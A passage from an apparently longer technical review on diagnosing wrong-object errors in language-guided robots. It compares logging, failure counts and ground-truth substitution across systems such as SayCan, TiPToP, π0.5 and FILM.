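The planner works only with these shapes, grasps and symbols. It searches for a sequence of picks and places that the arm can carry out without collisions. In the cracker example, the can blocks every grasp on the left packet, so the planner adds a step that moves the can first. The plan would show that the robot moved the can to reach the crackers, though an observer might think it had gone for the wrong object.

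### Goal and perception inside the same module

In TiPToP, an engineer can inspect both a phrase and a box, but a single call to Gemini produces both the boxes and the goal, so the boundary between goal and perception falls inside one module.

Suppose the user asks TiPToP to put the red mug on the tray, and its model returns the goal On(red_mug, tray) with a box labelled "red mug" around a red bowl. In a design where a language module writes the phrase and a separate detector then searches for it, this would be a perception error. TiPToP's model sees the instruction when it labels objects, so the output would be the same whether it looked for a mug and misidentified the bowl, or chose the bowl because it was red and labelled it "red mug" to match the request.

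If the goal were On(red_bowl, tray) and a box labelled "red bowl" were around the bowl, the error would still clearly be in the goal. The source is ambiguous when the label matches the request but not the object in the box.

Engineers could make perception errors easier to identify by splitting the model call in two. The first call would ask the model to label everything in the image without showing it the instruction, and the second would ask it to choose among the labelled objects. If the model labelled a bowl "mug" in the first call, that would be a perception error, because the instruction could not have influenced the label. The labels might be less useful, however, because a model that doesn't know the user wants peanut butter crackers may label every packet "snack".

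TiPToP uses two calls for one skill, erasing a whiteboard. The first call produces the goal of a clean whiteboard, and the second locates the writing. If the robot wiped the wrong part of the correct board, an engineer could look for the fault in the second call.

The records are more informative after the object has a box. The planner receives neither the original sentence nor the camera image, so it cannot reinterpret the request. If the box is around the mug but the arm grasps the bowl, the engineer can check whether the outline included part of the bowl or whether the robot assigned a grasp on the bowl to the mug. Shen and colleagues used such records to trace each failure in a set of trials to a module, most often grasping.

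The robot plans once and then moves without taking new images, so the records describe the scene only as it was when the camera took its images. If someone swaps the mug and the bowl after the robot plans its motion, every record may be correct, but the gripper will still close on the bowl.

### π0.5: images and words to motion

π0.5 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a network with two main parts. The first is a pretrained vision-language model, often called the backbone. The second, the action expert, is a smaller network that produces the movements.

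*HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that the open-source version has an 18-layer language model with about 2 billion parameters and an 18-layer action expert with only about 300 million. An image encoder turns patches of each camera image into vectors, or lists of numbers. These enter the language model together with the instruction and the robot's joint positions, both written as text. The action expert works out the next short sequence of movements from the language model's vectors, which it accesses through attention, a mechanism that lets one part of a network use information from another. In the version that Shen and colleagues tested, each sequence contained 15 sets of joint speeds and gripper commands, enough for one second of motion.

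### Flow matching

The action expert generates these movements by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a plausible action through a series of small corrections. During training, the developers take an action a from a demonstration and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)a + tε

The mixture is the demonstrated action at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network receives the mixture, t, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the action to the noise. To act, the robot starts with noise and follows the predicted direction backwards.

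In an invented example, the action is a single number, 0.4, and the noise is −1.0. The direction from action to noise is −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4. π0.5 takes ten steps from noise to action, so if the network predicts the direction perfectly, each step adds 0.14. The value moves to −0.86, then −0.72, and reaches 0.4 on the tenth step. The real network does this for all the numbers in a sequence of movements at once.

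*RoboMME* (2026) describes the result as transporting noise to the distribution of actions in the training data. If that data includes reaches both to the left and to the right in similar scenes, different starting noise can lead to either. A robot facing a mug and a bowl could therefore reach for the mug on one attempt and the bowl on the next, without any change in the scene or the request.

An engineer could save the numbers at all ten steps, but they would describe only the motion as it gradually became clearer, not its target object. The network may represent the mug somewhere in its vectors, and researchers can run experiments to look for that representation.

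*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes a similar point about π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7. Neither has a separate grounding module, so any link between words and objects has to form in the backbone. The paper concludes that grounding quality depends entirely on the backbone, because the action expert has no other access to the images and instruction. This goes too far as a guide to where errors arise, because the backbone could represent the right mug clearly and the action expert could still fail to use that information.

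### When π0.5 writes down a subtask

The full version of π0.5 does produce a record. Given a broad request such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", then generates movements for it. Black and colleagues express this as

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ),

where a is the sequence of movements, o contains the images and joint positions, ℓ is the user's request and ℓ̂ is the subtask. The first factor on the right does not contain ℓ, so the movements depend on the subtask and not directly on the request.

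Like SayCan, the full π0.5 writes a short phrase and then uses a trained network to turn that phrase and the camera images into motion. In both systems, an engineer can check whether "pick up the plate" was a sensible response to the request, but not which object the network treated as the plate. SayCan also records scores for the skills it rejected. π0.5 uses the same model to write the phrase and generate the movements, whereas SayCan uses separate networks.

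The two stages of π0.5 receive different images. Black and colleagues' mobile robots have four cameras. The model uses all four to write the subtask, but only the forward camera and the two wrist cameras to generate movements. A subtask could therefore correctly name a plate that appears only in the backward camera's image, and the images used to guide the arm would not contain it.

Many researchers use the open release of π₀.₅, which does not predict subtasks, according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*. It takes in images, joint positions and an instruction, and outputs only movements. If it brings the red bowl by mistake, there is no subtask phrase to compare with the request and no box to compare with the phrase.

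| Design | What it records about the chosen object | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | The description of the chosen skill, and two scores for every skill | Which object the skill's network reaches for, and whether a low feasibility score means a missed object or a difficult grasp |
| Code as Policies | The object's name, the code that selected it and the position returned by the detector | Why the detector matched the name to that position |
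| TiPToP | A labelled box, an outline, a symbolic goal and a motion plan | Whether a wrong label came from the handling of the instruction or the image |
| π0.5 with subtasks | A short phrase, such as "pick up the plate" | Which object in the images the network treats as the plate |
| π0.5, open release | Only the movements | Which object the network selected, and whether an error began with the words, the image or the control of the arm |

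## Failure counts from the logs of modular robots

When a modular robot fails, its builders can search the logs for the module that produced the bad output. They can then count how often each module was at fault across many failures. Such counts could show how often a robot chose the wrong object and where the choice went wrong, but their usefulness depends on which categories the builders used and how they assigned blame when several modules made mistakes.

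### Which errors SayCan's figures cover

In 2022, Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Three raters judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction, and three judged whether the robot achieved it. Two of the three votes decided each question. The plan was valid for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures fell to 81% and 60%.

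Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to affordances, their term for the feasibility scores. They do not say outright which errors they counted, but the 65% cannot be a share of all the failures in the mock kitchen. The success rates for each type of instruction imply that the robot produced 85 valid plans and completed 75 of the 101 tasks there. At least ten of the 26 failures therefore followed a valid plan, so the language model could have caused at most 16 of them, or 62%.

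The split almost certainly covers only faulty plans, and one caption gives it right after the planning success rate. But the numbers don't quite fit the mock kitchen, because 10 of 16 is 63% and 11 of 16 is 69%. Ahn and colleagues may have also included plans from the real kitchen.

If the split covers only plans, it leaves out every failure inside a skill, such as when a robot correctly plans to pick up the apple but picks up an orange. Many of the language model's errors also did not involve choosing the wrong object. On the longest tasks, it usually failed by stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Wrong-object errors were more likely with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", because the model handled negation poorly.

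### TiPToP's 55 failures

Shen and colleagues published a more detailed count for TiPToP. In each of 173 trials, they put a random set of objects on a table in random positions and wrote a suitable instruction. They judged success by hand and used logs and visualizations to trace the 55 failures:

| Cause | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | The gripper missed the object or held it unstably |
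| Scene completion | 13 | The robot's estimate of an object's shape was too large or too small, which led to collisions |
| Vision-language model | 6 | Gemini misdetected an object or drew an incorrect box |
| Planner | 5 | The planner found no workable plan in the time allowed |

The vision-language model caused referent errors in few, if any, of these trials. In 52 of the 173 trials, the table held no distractors and the instruction was simply "put the object into the container", so the robot had little chance to pick the wrong object. The other 121 trials included distractors and instructions such as "put the soft yellow object into the box". If all six of Gemini's failures occurred in those 121 trials, the failure rate there was 5%.

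We can't sort the six failures into goal errors and perception errors. The category combines objects that Gemini misdetected with boxes it drew incorrectly, and some of these mistakes may have left the robot without a plan rather than sending it to the wrong object. To examine a wrong box, we would need the instruction, label and symbolic goal from that trial, but Shen and colleagues published only the total.

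Those records might still not show where the error came from, because the same call to Gemini produces both the boxes and the goal. The prompt includes instructions to name objects to suit the task and, if the task involves a red apple, to "make sure that 'red' appears in the name of the apple". Gemini might therefore label a box around a tomato "red apple" because of the wording of the request, rather than because it misidentified the fruit.

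An error would be easier to recognize if the log showed a wrong goal alongside correctly labelled boxes. The published description of the category mentions only detections and boxes, so either no such error occurred or Shen and colleagues counted it in the same category.

The grasping category can also include failures with different causes. A gripper can miss because the grasp-proposing model chose a poor position, the depth estimate was off, or the arm strayed from its planned path. Shen and colleagues note that an arm less than a centimetre off its path can fail to grasp an object. Their controller keeps the hand within about 5 mm of its path, which they consider accurate enough for their tasks, but none of their four categories covers controller errors.

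### Separating grounding from detection

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between failing to detect an object and failing to match it to the instruction in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*. They tested a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base, in ten scenes of seven objects each. The objects were spread out in five scenes and stacked or crowded together in the other five. The instructions covered whole categories, such as "pick all medical objects", and were deliberately ambiguous. The robot could ask the user a question before acting.

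A detector first proposes regions of the image that may contain objects, and a vision-language model then decides which match the instruction. Zhang and colleagues add a separate estimate of how reliable each decision is. They look up similar images and phrases in a labelled collection and check how often the model was right about them. If the model was often wrong, or if the collection contains few similar cases, the robot has reason to ask for clarification.

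The published definitions follow the order of these steps. In a detection failure, the detector misses an object or reports one that isn't there. In a grounding failure, the robot associates the instruction with the wrong object. An engineer with the saved regions could therefore check whether the requested object had a region. If it had none, the detector failed, and if it had one but the robot chose another, grounding failed. Zhang and colleagues do not say who labelled the failures or whether anyone checked the labels.

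They ran 70 trials with each of five methods. The first three use the new estimates of uncertainty:

| Method | Grounding | Detection | Grasping | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner weighs asking against acting; Qwen2.5-VL words the questions | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple threshold for asking; Qwen2.5-VL words the questions | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple threshold for asking; GPT-5.1 words the questions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
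| GPT-5.1 decides when to ask, using the same perception modules | 28 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 chooses actions directly | 26 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A relation failure means the robot tried to grasp an object that another object was blocking. Across all five methods, grounding accounts for 73 of the 83 failures.

Wrong-object errors can fall into more than one of these columns. If the robot identifies the right object but its gripper closes on a neighbour, Zhang and colleagues count it as a grasping failure, as they do when the gripper picks up two objects at once. A detection failure could also cause a wrong-object error. If the detector returns no region for the mug, the robot may pick up the bowl instead.

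The grounding column does not separate goal errors from perception errors either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that mistakes disinfectant for hairspray. The model may have failed to read the label, or it may have read it and still matched the bottle to the request. In both cases, the detector found the bottle and the robot wrongly chose it.

Comparing the methods reveals more than the labels alone. The robot in the fourth row uses the same modules for detection, grounding and grasping as the robots in the first three, but GPT-5.1 decides when to ask and when to act. This robot had 28 grounding failures, compared with 8 and 9 for the first two methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 committed too early. An engineer who relied on the label "grounding failure" would look for the fault in the model that matches words to objects, although the first two methods avoided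 most of these failures by deciding better when to ask.

The second and third methods differ only in the model that phrases the questions. Grounding failures fell from 9 to 2 when GPT-5.1 replaced Qwen2.5-VL in that role. A person answered the questions, so a good question could have helped a robot that misunderstood the request as well as one that misidentified an object.

The 70 trials are also not fully independent, because Zhang and colleagues count seven objects in each of ten scenes. A robot that misunderstands "medical objects" could fail on several objects in the same scene, so 28 failures may come from far fewer misunderstandings.

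### When a robot corrects its own mistake

A further problem is that an early mistake may not affect the outcome if the robot checks its work and tries again. *NovaPlan* (Fu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that generates a short video of a human hand performing the next step. The robot tracks the object or the hand in the video to work out how to move its own arm, then compares the result with the video's last frame and attempts a repair if they differ.

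Fu and colleagues recorded the highest failure rates in the modules that measure positions, at 20.0% for tracking objects in 3D and 12.9% for estimating depth. Calibrating the generated hand failed 6.7% of the time, and choosing and executing grasps failed 5.9% of the time. Selecting a video and checking the result of a step each failed 1.2% of the time. They recorded no failures in the module that outlines objects in the image, which is the module most likely to pick out the wrong object, but they did not test cluttered scenes.

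These percentages measure something different from TiPToP's counts. Most of them correspond to whole numbers out of 85, the number of actions the robot took across three long tasks. If the percentages are shares of those actions, object tracking failed in 17 actions and depth estimation in 11. But only 7 of the 30 attempts at those tasks failed, so the robot seems to have worked around many of its module failures. For example, when it lost track of the object, it could follow the hand in the video.

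Anyone counting failed trials must decide how to treat mistakes that the robot later corrected. A first-failure rule attributes each failed trial to the earliest stage that went wrong, which in a modular robot is the first module to produce an unusable output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, instead attribute it to the earliest error that the robot never resolved.

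Researchers studied a simulated household robot in which a planner chooses subtasks and a VLA carries them out. For each error in a failed episode, they checked whether the robot completed the affected subtask within its next three replanning attempts. If so, they treated the error as recovered and ignored it. Otherwise, they looked through the rest of the episode for the earliest unresolved error that prevented the robot from finishing. Under this rule, an episode in which the robot never managed to pick up an object counts as a grasping failure, even if the robot later made the movements for putting the object down.

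The two rules can give different answers for the same trial. Suppose a user asks a robot to carry the red mug to the table:

1. The detector puts its box around the red bowl, and the robot picks up the bowl.
2. The robot takes a new image and replans. It puts the bowl back and picks up the mug.
3. The robot drives to the table but stops too far away to reach it, and never corrects its position.

The first-failure rule attributes the failure to the detector, because its box was the first unusable output. Wang and colleagues' rule attributes it to the position of the base, because the robot had recovered from the detector's mistake by its next plan. The failure therefore counts as a referent error only under the first-failure rule.

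Wang and colleagues' rule better explains why the mug never reached the table. A correct box in step 1 would have saved some time, but the robot would probably still have stopped too far away. The first-failure rule is better at recording that the robot picked up the wrong object. Neither rule would count the bowl if the robot had gone on to deliver the mug, because both apply only to failed trials. To measure how often a robot goes for the wrong object, a team would have to log every such attempt, including those in successful trials.

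A first-failure count can also make later modules look more reliable than they are. If the detector selects the bowl instead of the mug and the trial ends there, the log won't show whether the robot could have grasped the mug.

### How well reviewers agree

Wang and colleagues ran 20 tasks five times each, and the robot failed in 81 of the 100 episodes. They attributed 17 failures to task planning, 21 to navigation and the position of the base, and 43 to manipulation. Three independent runs of Codex, an AI coding agent, suggested labels, which human reviewers checked against the rule. The reviewers had the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of every object's position, a record that engineers working with a physical robot would not normally have.

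To test the labels, three reviewers assessed a random sample of 30 failed episodes and agreed unanimously on 26. Wang and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. This statistic compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of reviewer pairs who chose the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected if reviewers had assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

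We can roughly reproduce the figure. If two of the three reviewers agreed in each of the four disputed episodes, then one of the three possible pairs agreed each time, so P = (26 + 4/3)/30, or about 0.91. If the reviewers chose among planning, navigation and manipulation in the proportions found across all 81 failures, Pₑ = 0.21² + 0.26² + 0.53², or about 0.39. These values give a kappa of 0.85. The close match suggests that the figure measures agreement on these three broad stages rather than on more specific causes.

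The three reviewers agreed strongly, but they were answering a coarser question than ours. Planning failures include episodes in which the planner chose the wrong target and others in which it lost track of what it had already done. Manipulation failures include errors in locating the target and poor grasps of the right object. Referent errors could therefore appear under either heading, and we could not count them from the labels even if the reviewers agreed on every one.

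Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong. If all three saw the same suggestions from Codex, a persuasive but mistaken diagnosis could have influenced them all. Their agreement shows that different people can apply the rule consistently, but not that fixing the stage they blamed would have made the episode succeed.

Based on their diagnosis, Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and added guidance from demonstration videos, a visual memory, and corrections to the position of the base and the hand. Success rose from 19% to 47% on the original episodes and from 18% to 49% on new ones. The improvement supports their overall account of where the robot was failing, but it does not show that the label on any particular episode is correct.

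### From blame to cause

Logs give the strongest evidence when an output is visibly wrong, such as a box labelled "mug" around a bowl, because anyone with the image can check it. The evidence is weaker when each output looks reasonable but the robot still fails, for example when a highly rated grasp slips.

In most of these studies, readers also have to rely on the builders' own judgement. Shen and colleagues built TiPToP and diagnosed its failures themselves, and they do not state a rule for trials in which several modules went wrong. Builders know their system best, but they also choose the categories, and a fault that has no category will be counted under another one. Publishing the records of each failed trial would let others check the diagnosis.

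The counts also depend on which instructions are tested. Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, had eight language models write code for a simulated robot arm and varied how much the instruction specified. On a task of putting rubbish in a bin, the average success rate was 50% when the instruction gave only an object and an action, as in "throw the rubbish". It rose to 69% when the instruction also stated the purpose and a condition, such as the space the arm could move in.

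Even a perfectly labelled log is observational, so it can't show what would have happened if a module had produced a good output instead of a bad one. TiPToP might have succeeded in all 31 trials with grasping failures if its grasps had been better, or it might have collided with something in a few of them because it had misjudged an object's shape.

A failure log also leaves out the errors that a module prevented. If Ahn and colleagues' 35% applies to the 16 faulty plans in the mock kitchen, SayCan's feasibility scores caused about six of them. But when Ahn and colleagues removed the scores and let the language model choose skills alone, the share of valid plans fell from 84% to 67%, which is 17 more faulty plans.

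## Replacing one module with ground truth

Engineers can use ground-truth substitution to find out what a better output from one module would have changed. They run the robot again on the same task, replace that module's output with the correct answer, and leave the other modules alone. If the robot brought the red bowl because its detector had boxed the bowl, putting the box around the mug instead should make it bring the mug. If it still brings the bowl, the detector was not the only problem.

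Over many trials, the gain from repairing a module m is

G(m) = S(m true) − S(normal),

where S is the success rate. This is stronger evidence than a log because the engineers have changed only one thing and can measure the effect.

Replacing a module's output with ground truth requires knowing the correct output. A simulator can supply it automatically, but for a real table people have to work it out. The output must also be something they can write down, such as a phrase, a bounding box or a position. Many robots behave partly at random, so one rerun may succeed by luck, and engineers need to compare success rates over many trials. The gain they measure comes from perfect output, so a real improvement to the module will usually bring less.

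### FILM and its four parts

*FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) substituted ground truth for individual modules on ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated homes. Its success rates are now of historical interest, but the study is still useful because few teams have tried ground-truth language and perception in the same robot and also published a table of the robot's errors.

A typical instruction is "Put a heated apple on the counter". FILM handles it in four parts:

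1. **Language.** Text classifiers assign the instruction to one of seven task types and pick out details such as the object and its destination. These fill the blanks in a handwritten template, which gives a list of subtasks: pick up the apple, put it in the microwave, and so on.
2. **Mapping.** One network estimates the distance to each point in the camera image (depth), and another outlines the objects and labels them by category (segmentation). FILM combines the two into a top-down map with 5 cm cells.
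3. **Search.** If the apple is not yet on the map, a network predicts where it might be from the furniture found so far.
4. **Control.** Fixed rules drive the robot to the nearest object of the right category and carry out the subtask.

The language part uses only the text, and the mapping part never receives the full instruction. The map stores categories, so FILM can confuse a mug with a bowl, but it has no way to select a red mug over a blue one.

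Min and colleagues tested the robot on 820 tasks in homes it had trained in and 821 in new homes. They replaced its segmentation, depth and language outputs with correct ones:

| Correct outputs supplied | Success in familiar homes | Success in new homes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 20.1% |
| Segmentation | 34.0% | 29.4% |
| Depth | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Segmentation and depth | 43.2% | 55.1% |
| Segmentation, depth and language | 47.4% | 62.5% |

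True depth added 10.6 points in new homes but only 2.0 in familiar ones, perhaps because the team had already fine-tuned the depth networks in the training homes. The test used only four rooms in new homes, so the size of the difference may depend on those rooms.

These gains do not measure referent errors alone. True segmentation would raise the success rate by stopping FILM from mistaking a bowl for a mug, but also by helping the robot find a mug it had missed or grasp one it had outlined badly.

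### Why gains do not add up

In new homes, ground-truth segmentation alone added 9.3 points and ground-truth depth alone added 10.6. Using both added 35.0, more than the 19.9 points that the separate gains add up to. The map needs both outputs to be right, because an apple on the map is useless to the robot if either its label or its position is wrong.

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what happens in individual trials. Suppose engineers ask a robot for the red mug in 100 trials, and test it with its own language and perception outputs or with true ones.

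| | Robot's own perception | True perception |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot's own language** | 40 successes | 60 successes |
| **True language** | 55 successes | 90 successes |

True language adds 15 successes and true perception adds 20, but the two together add 50. The following mix of trials, also invented, would produce these results:

| What the robot needs to succeed | Trials |
|---|---|
| No repair | 40 |
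| True language | 10 |
| True perception | 15 |
| Either one | 5 |
| Both | 20 |
| Something else, such as a better grasp | 10 |

Either repair would rescue, for example, a trial in which the language module writes "red cup" and the detector boxes the red bowl in response. The same detector would have found the mug if the phrase had been "red mug". A perfect detector would also have chosen the mug, as the closest match to "red cup".

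In a trial that needs both repairs, the correct target might be a red mug, but the language module might output "blue mug" and the detector tends to label bowls as mugs. If engineers correct only the phrase, the detector boxes the red bowl, and if they correct only the detector, the robot fetches the blue mug.

As long as no repair turns a success into a failure, the four success counts reveal the balance between these two kinds of trial:

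S(both) − S(language) − S(perception) + S(normal) = B − E

B is the number of trials that need both repairs, and E is the number that either repair alone would rescue. Here 90 − 55 − 60 + 40 = 15, which matches B − E = 20 − 5. The same calculation for segmentation and depth in FILM's results gives 15.1 points in new homes and 7.2 in familiar ones. If we assume that neither repair did harm and ignore random variation, at least 15% of the tasks in new homes needed both repairs.

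These results complicate the definition of localization as finding the component whose correction would have prevented the error. Two components fit that definition in the five trials that either repair alone would fix, and no single component fits it in the 20 trials that need both repairs.

The order of the repairs matters too. True language adds 15 successes if engineers supply it first and 30 if they supply it after true perception. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over both orders and gives 22.5 for language and 27.5 for perception. These figures divide the credit for the 50 successes that the two repairs add together, but they do not show what went wrong in any particular trial.

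### Does FILM's error table agree?

Min and colleagues also sorted FILM's failures by cause. When a failed episode contained several errors, they counted the one from the earliest stage, which is a version of the first-failure rule.

| Cause | Familiar homes | New homes |
|---|---|---|
| Target object not found | 23.3% | 26.1% |
| Language processing | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Object in a closed cabinet, drawer or similar | 18.4% | 16.2% |
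| Collisions | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Failed interaction with the object | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Other | 25.8% | 13.7% |

The error table's percentages for language errors seem large beside the gains from ground-truth language, which were 4.2 points in familiar homes and 7.4 in new ones. Part of the difference arises because the table gives percentages of failures, while the gains are measured over all tasks. FILM failed 79.9% of the tasks in new homes, so language errors affected about 19.6% of all tasks there, compared with 14.0% in familiar homes.

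Correcting the language still rescued well under half of those tasks, even with perfect perception. This is partly because FILM processes the instruction first, so under the counting rule a misread instruction always counts as the cause, whatever else would have gone wrong later. In the invented example, the same rule would attribute 35 of the 60 failures to language, although correcting the language alone would rescue only 15.

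The rule may not be the whole explanation. If we assume that FILM failed whenever it misparsed an instruction, then with ground-truth perception it succeeded on about 68% of the new-home tasks whose instructions it parsed correctly. At that rate, ground-truth language should have added about 13 points, but it added only 7.4. Perhaps the tasks with the hardest instructions were also the hardest to carry out, or some of the errors labelled as language processing had little effect.

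Min and colleagues corrected the language only after correcting the perception. A similar calculation with FILM's own perception suggests that ground-truth language alone would have added about 5 points in new homes, or fewer if those tasks were harder than average. An engineer who relied on the error table might therefore start with a module responsible for a quarter of the failures and gain less than expected.

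The same engineer might overlook depth, which has no row in the error table even though fixing it was the single repair that helped most in new homes. Depth errors are instead spread across other rows, such as collisions and the loops of repeated actions that the team counted under "other". Segmentation errors likewise contribute to objects not found and to failed interactions. The two sets of results are compatible, but the error table records where trouble first appeared, while the substitutions measure how much a repair would help.

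Some failures lie outside language and perception. With all three language and perception outputs correct, FILM failed 37.5% of tasks in new homes and 52.6% in familiar ones. It was not designed to search inside closed cabinets and drawers, so perfect labels for everything in view could not help it find an apple in the fridge.

### When perception changes the goal

FILM's depth networks came from HLSM, an earlier system for the same benchmark. In *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution*, Blukis, Paxton and colleagues (2021) trained HLSM's segmentation and depth networks separately, so engineers can substitute true values for either one, as in FILM. In HLSM, the substitution would also affect which subgoals the system chooses, because it bases each new one on the instruction and its current map of the room, whereas FILM fixes its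 list of subtasks before it moves.

HLSM also picks subgoals partly at random so that it can try something different after a failure. Blukis and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a cup because it could not find a mug. Its record would contain the subgoal "pick up the cup", which looks like a goal error. If the segmentation network had missed a mug in plain view, replacing its output with true segmentation would put the mug on the map, and the robot would have no reason to pick up the cup. This would show that the wrong subgoal came from a perception error.

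### True object states in CaP-X

A more recent benchmark includes this kind of substitution in its design. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models that control robots by writing programs, as in Code as Policies. The models attempted seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, with 100 trials per task at each difficulty level.

At level S1, the functions that locate objects return the simulator's true outlines and positions. At S2, the same high-level functions rely on camera images and real perception models. The difference in success between S1 and S2 therefore estimates how much perception errors reduce success. Fu and colleagues introduced S1 to distinguish faulty programs from errors in visual estimation.

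Average success across the models was higher at S1 than at S2, so some programs that would have worked with true positions failed with estimated ones. Failures that remain at S1 must come from the program or the movement, not from perception.

Two other levels, S3 and S4, replace the high-level functions with more basic ones, which makes the programs harder to write. According to the project's website, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, all the models improved substantially from S4 to S1, and the weaker ones improved most. Both programming and perception become easier between those levels, so only the step from S2 to S1 isolates the effect of perfect perception.

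Fu and colleagues also ran an experiment that works in the other direction, improving the programs while leaving perception as it was. They took a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and trained it by reinforcement learning at S1. They avoided S2 for training because a correct program could fail there through a perception error, and the model would then be penalized for good code. Afterwards they tested it with S2's imperfect perception:

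| Task | Before training | After training | Program written by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack one cube on another | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill | 30% | 93% | 100% |

Better programs removed most of the failures in lifting and wiping, so most of those failures were not due to perception alone. A more cautious program that could tolerate an inaccurate position may have been enough to prevent some of them. The cause of the stacking failures is less clear, since more than half the attempts still failed.

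When told to stack a red cube on a green one, a real robot running the untrained model's code sometimes reached for the green cube first. In an example of that code, the program looks up both cubes under their correct names, but skips grasping the red one and goes straight to the place where it should be put down. An observer could easily mistake this for confusion between the two colours. The trained model completed the task in 19 of 25 attempts on the real robot, compared with 3 before training.

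Perception can also cause wrong-object errors in such robots. In a separate set of grocery tasks, Fu and colleagues found that the segmentation model SAM 3 often outlined the can of tomato sauce when a program prompted it for the can of alphabet soup. Replacing SAM 3's outline with the correct one would fix this error and so show that it came from SAM 3. It would not show whether SAM 3 had failed to recognize the label or had given too much weight to the word "can".

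The comparison between S1 and S2 probably provides little evidence about wrong-object errors. Its seven tasks mostly involve a few distinct objects, such as cubes of different colours, so perception errors may lower performance more through inaccurate positions than through mistaken identities.

### A vague description and four avocados

Substitution assumes each module has a correct output, but sometimes two modules each do something reasonable and the error arises between them. *PhysCaP* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that squeezes or lifts objects to measure properties a camera cannot detect. In one task, it has to find the only ripe avocado among four. Two are green and clearly unripe. The other two are dark, but only one is soft.

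The robot's planner decides whether it needs more measurements and lists possible ones, and a second agent ranks them. For the top-ranked measurement, a coding agent writes a program that describes the avocado in words, and a vision model called Molmo2 converts the description into a point in the image. If the coding agent's description fits more than one avocado, the robot may squeeze the wrong one.

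Suppose the top-ranked measurement is of the dark avocado on the left, and the coding agent describes it as "dark avocado". Molmo2 then points to the dark avocado on the right, which also matches the description. An engineer who checked the description against the left avocado and the point against the description would find a match both times.

It is also unclear what the correct output from Molmo2 would be, because "dark avocado" fits two avocados in this scene. If the engineer supplies the location of the left one, the robot will squeeze the correct avocado, and the fault will seem to lie in the vision model. But the engineer has used information that the vision model never received. Changing the phrase to "the dark avocado on the left" would also fix the error, and it is a more plausible repair because the planner already had the missing information.

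Lin and colleagues instruct the planner to identify objects by position, with phrases such as "left-most cup". In one example with drink cans, the planner labels the objects "can_0" to "can_3" and mentions their colours. Colour is enough to tell four different cans apart, but it would not be enough for two dark avocados. A model that searches an image by description also can't use a label such as "can_2" to find the right object. The modules need a shared way to refer to one particular object, such as a saved outline or a marked position.

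The robot can still choose the wrong object after measuring stiffness. If it squeezes the soft avocado but records the result under the hard one's name, every later decision can follow correctly from the record and still put the wrong avocado on the tray. Supplying the true stiffness of the avocado in the gripper would not help, because the measurement was already accurate.

### Repairs that make things worse

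Making one module more accurate can also make the whole system less successful. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found this in a system that captions photographs (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2016). The system has no robot arm, but its modules pass readable outputs to each other, as they do in a modular robot. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model that never receives the picture turns those words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picks the best match.

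No simulator could provide the correct answers for ordinary photographs, so Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each component's output. They fed the corrections back into the system and asked people to rate the new captions. All the corrections for 1,000 images cost $1,850. A robotics team could use the same approach with recorded camera images, but it would still have to run the arm again to see what the corrected boxes change.

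| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector's words for objects | 69.1% |
| Detector's words for activities | 57.1% |
| All the detector's words | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. The substitutions showed the opposite, which is a reason to be cautious about diagnoses based only on a builder's judgement.

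Correcting the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions by 0.7 percentage points, or seven images in 1,000. This fall might be due to chance, but individual examples show how correcting a word can make a caption worse. The language model sometimes misused a correct word, producing captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. With the word removed, the language model assigned too low a probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

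Something similar can happen in a robot when two errors cancel out. Suppose the user wants the red mug and the language module outputs "red bowl", but the detector mistakenly boxes the mug. If engineers replace the detector's output with the ground truth, the robot brings the bowl, and its success rate falls. They should keep the better detector and correct the language module's phrase.

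## Observing end-to-end policies when the instruction or scene changes

The open release of π0.5 outputs only movements, so if it reaches for the red bowl, an investigator has no phrase or bounding box to check. The investigator can still change one input, such as the name in the instruction or the position of the mug, and watch which object the arm approaches. A wrong goal and a perception error can produce the same movements, so these tests rarely show which one occurred. But they can rule out particular explanations, and they sometimes reveal an error of neither kind.

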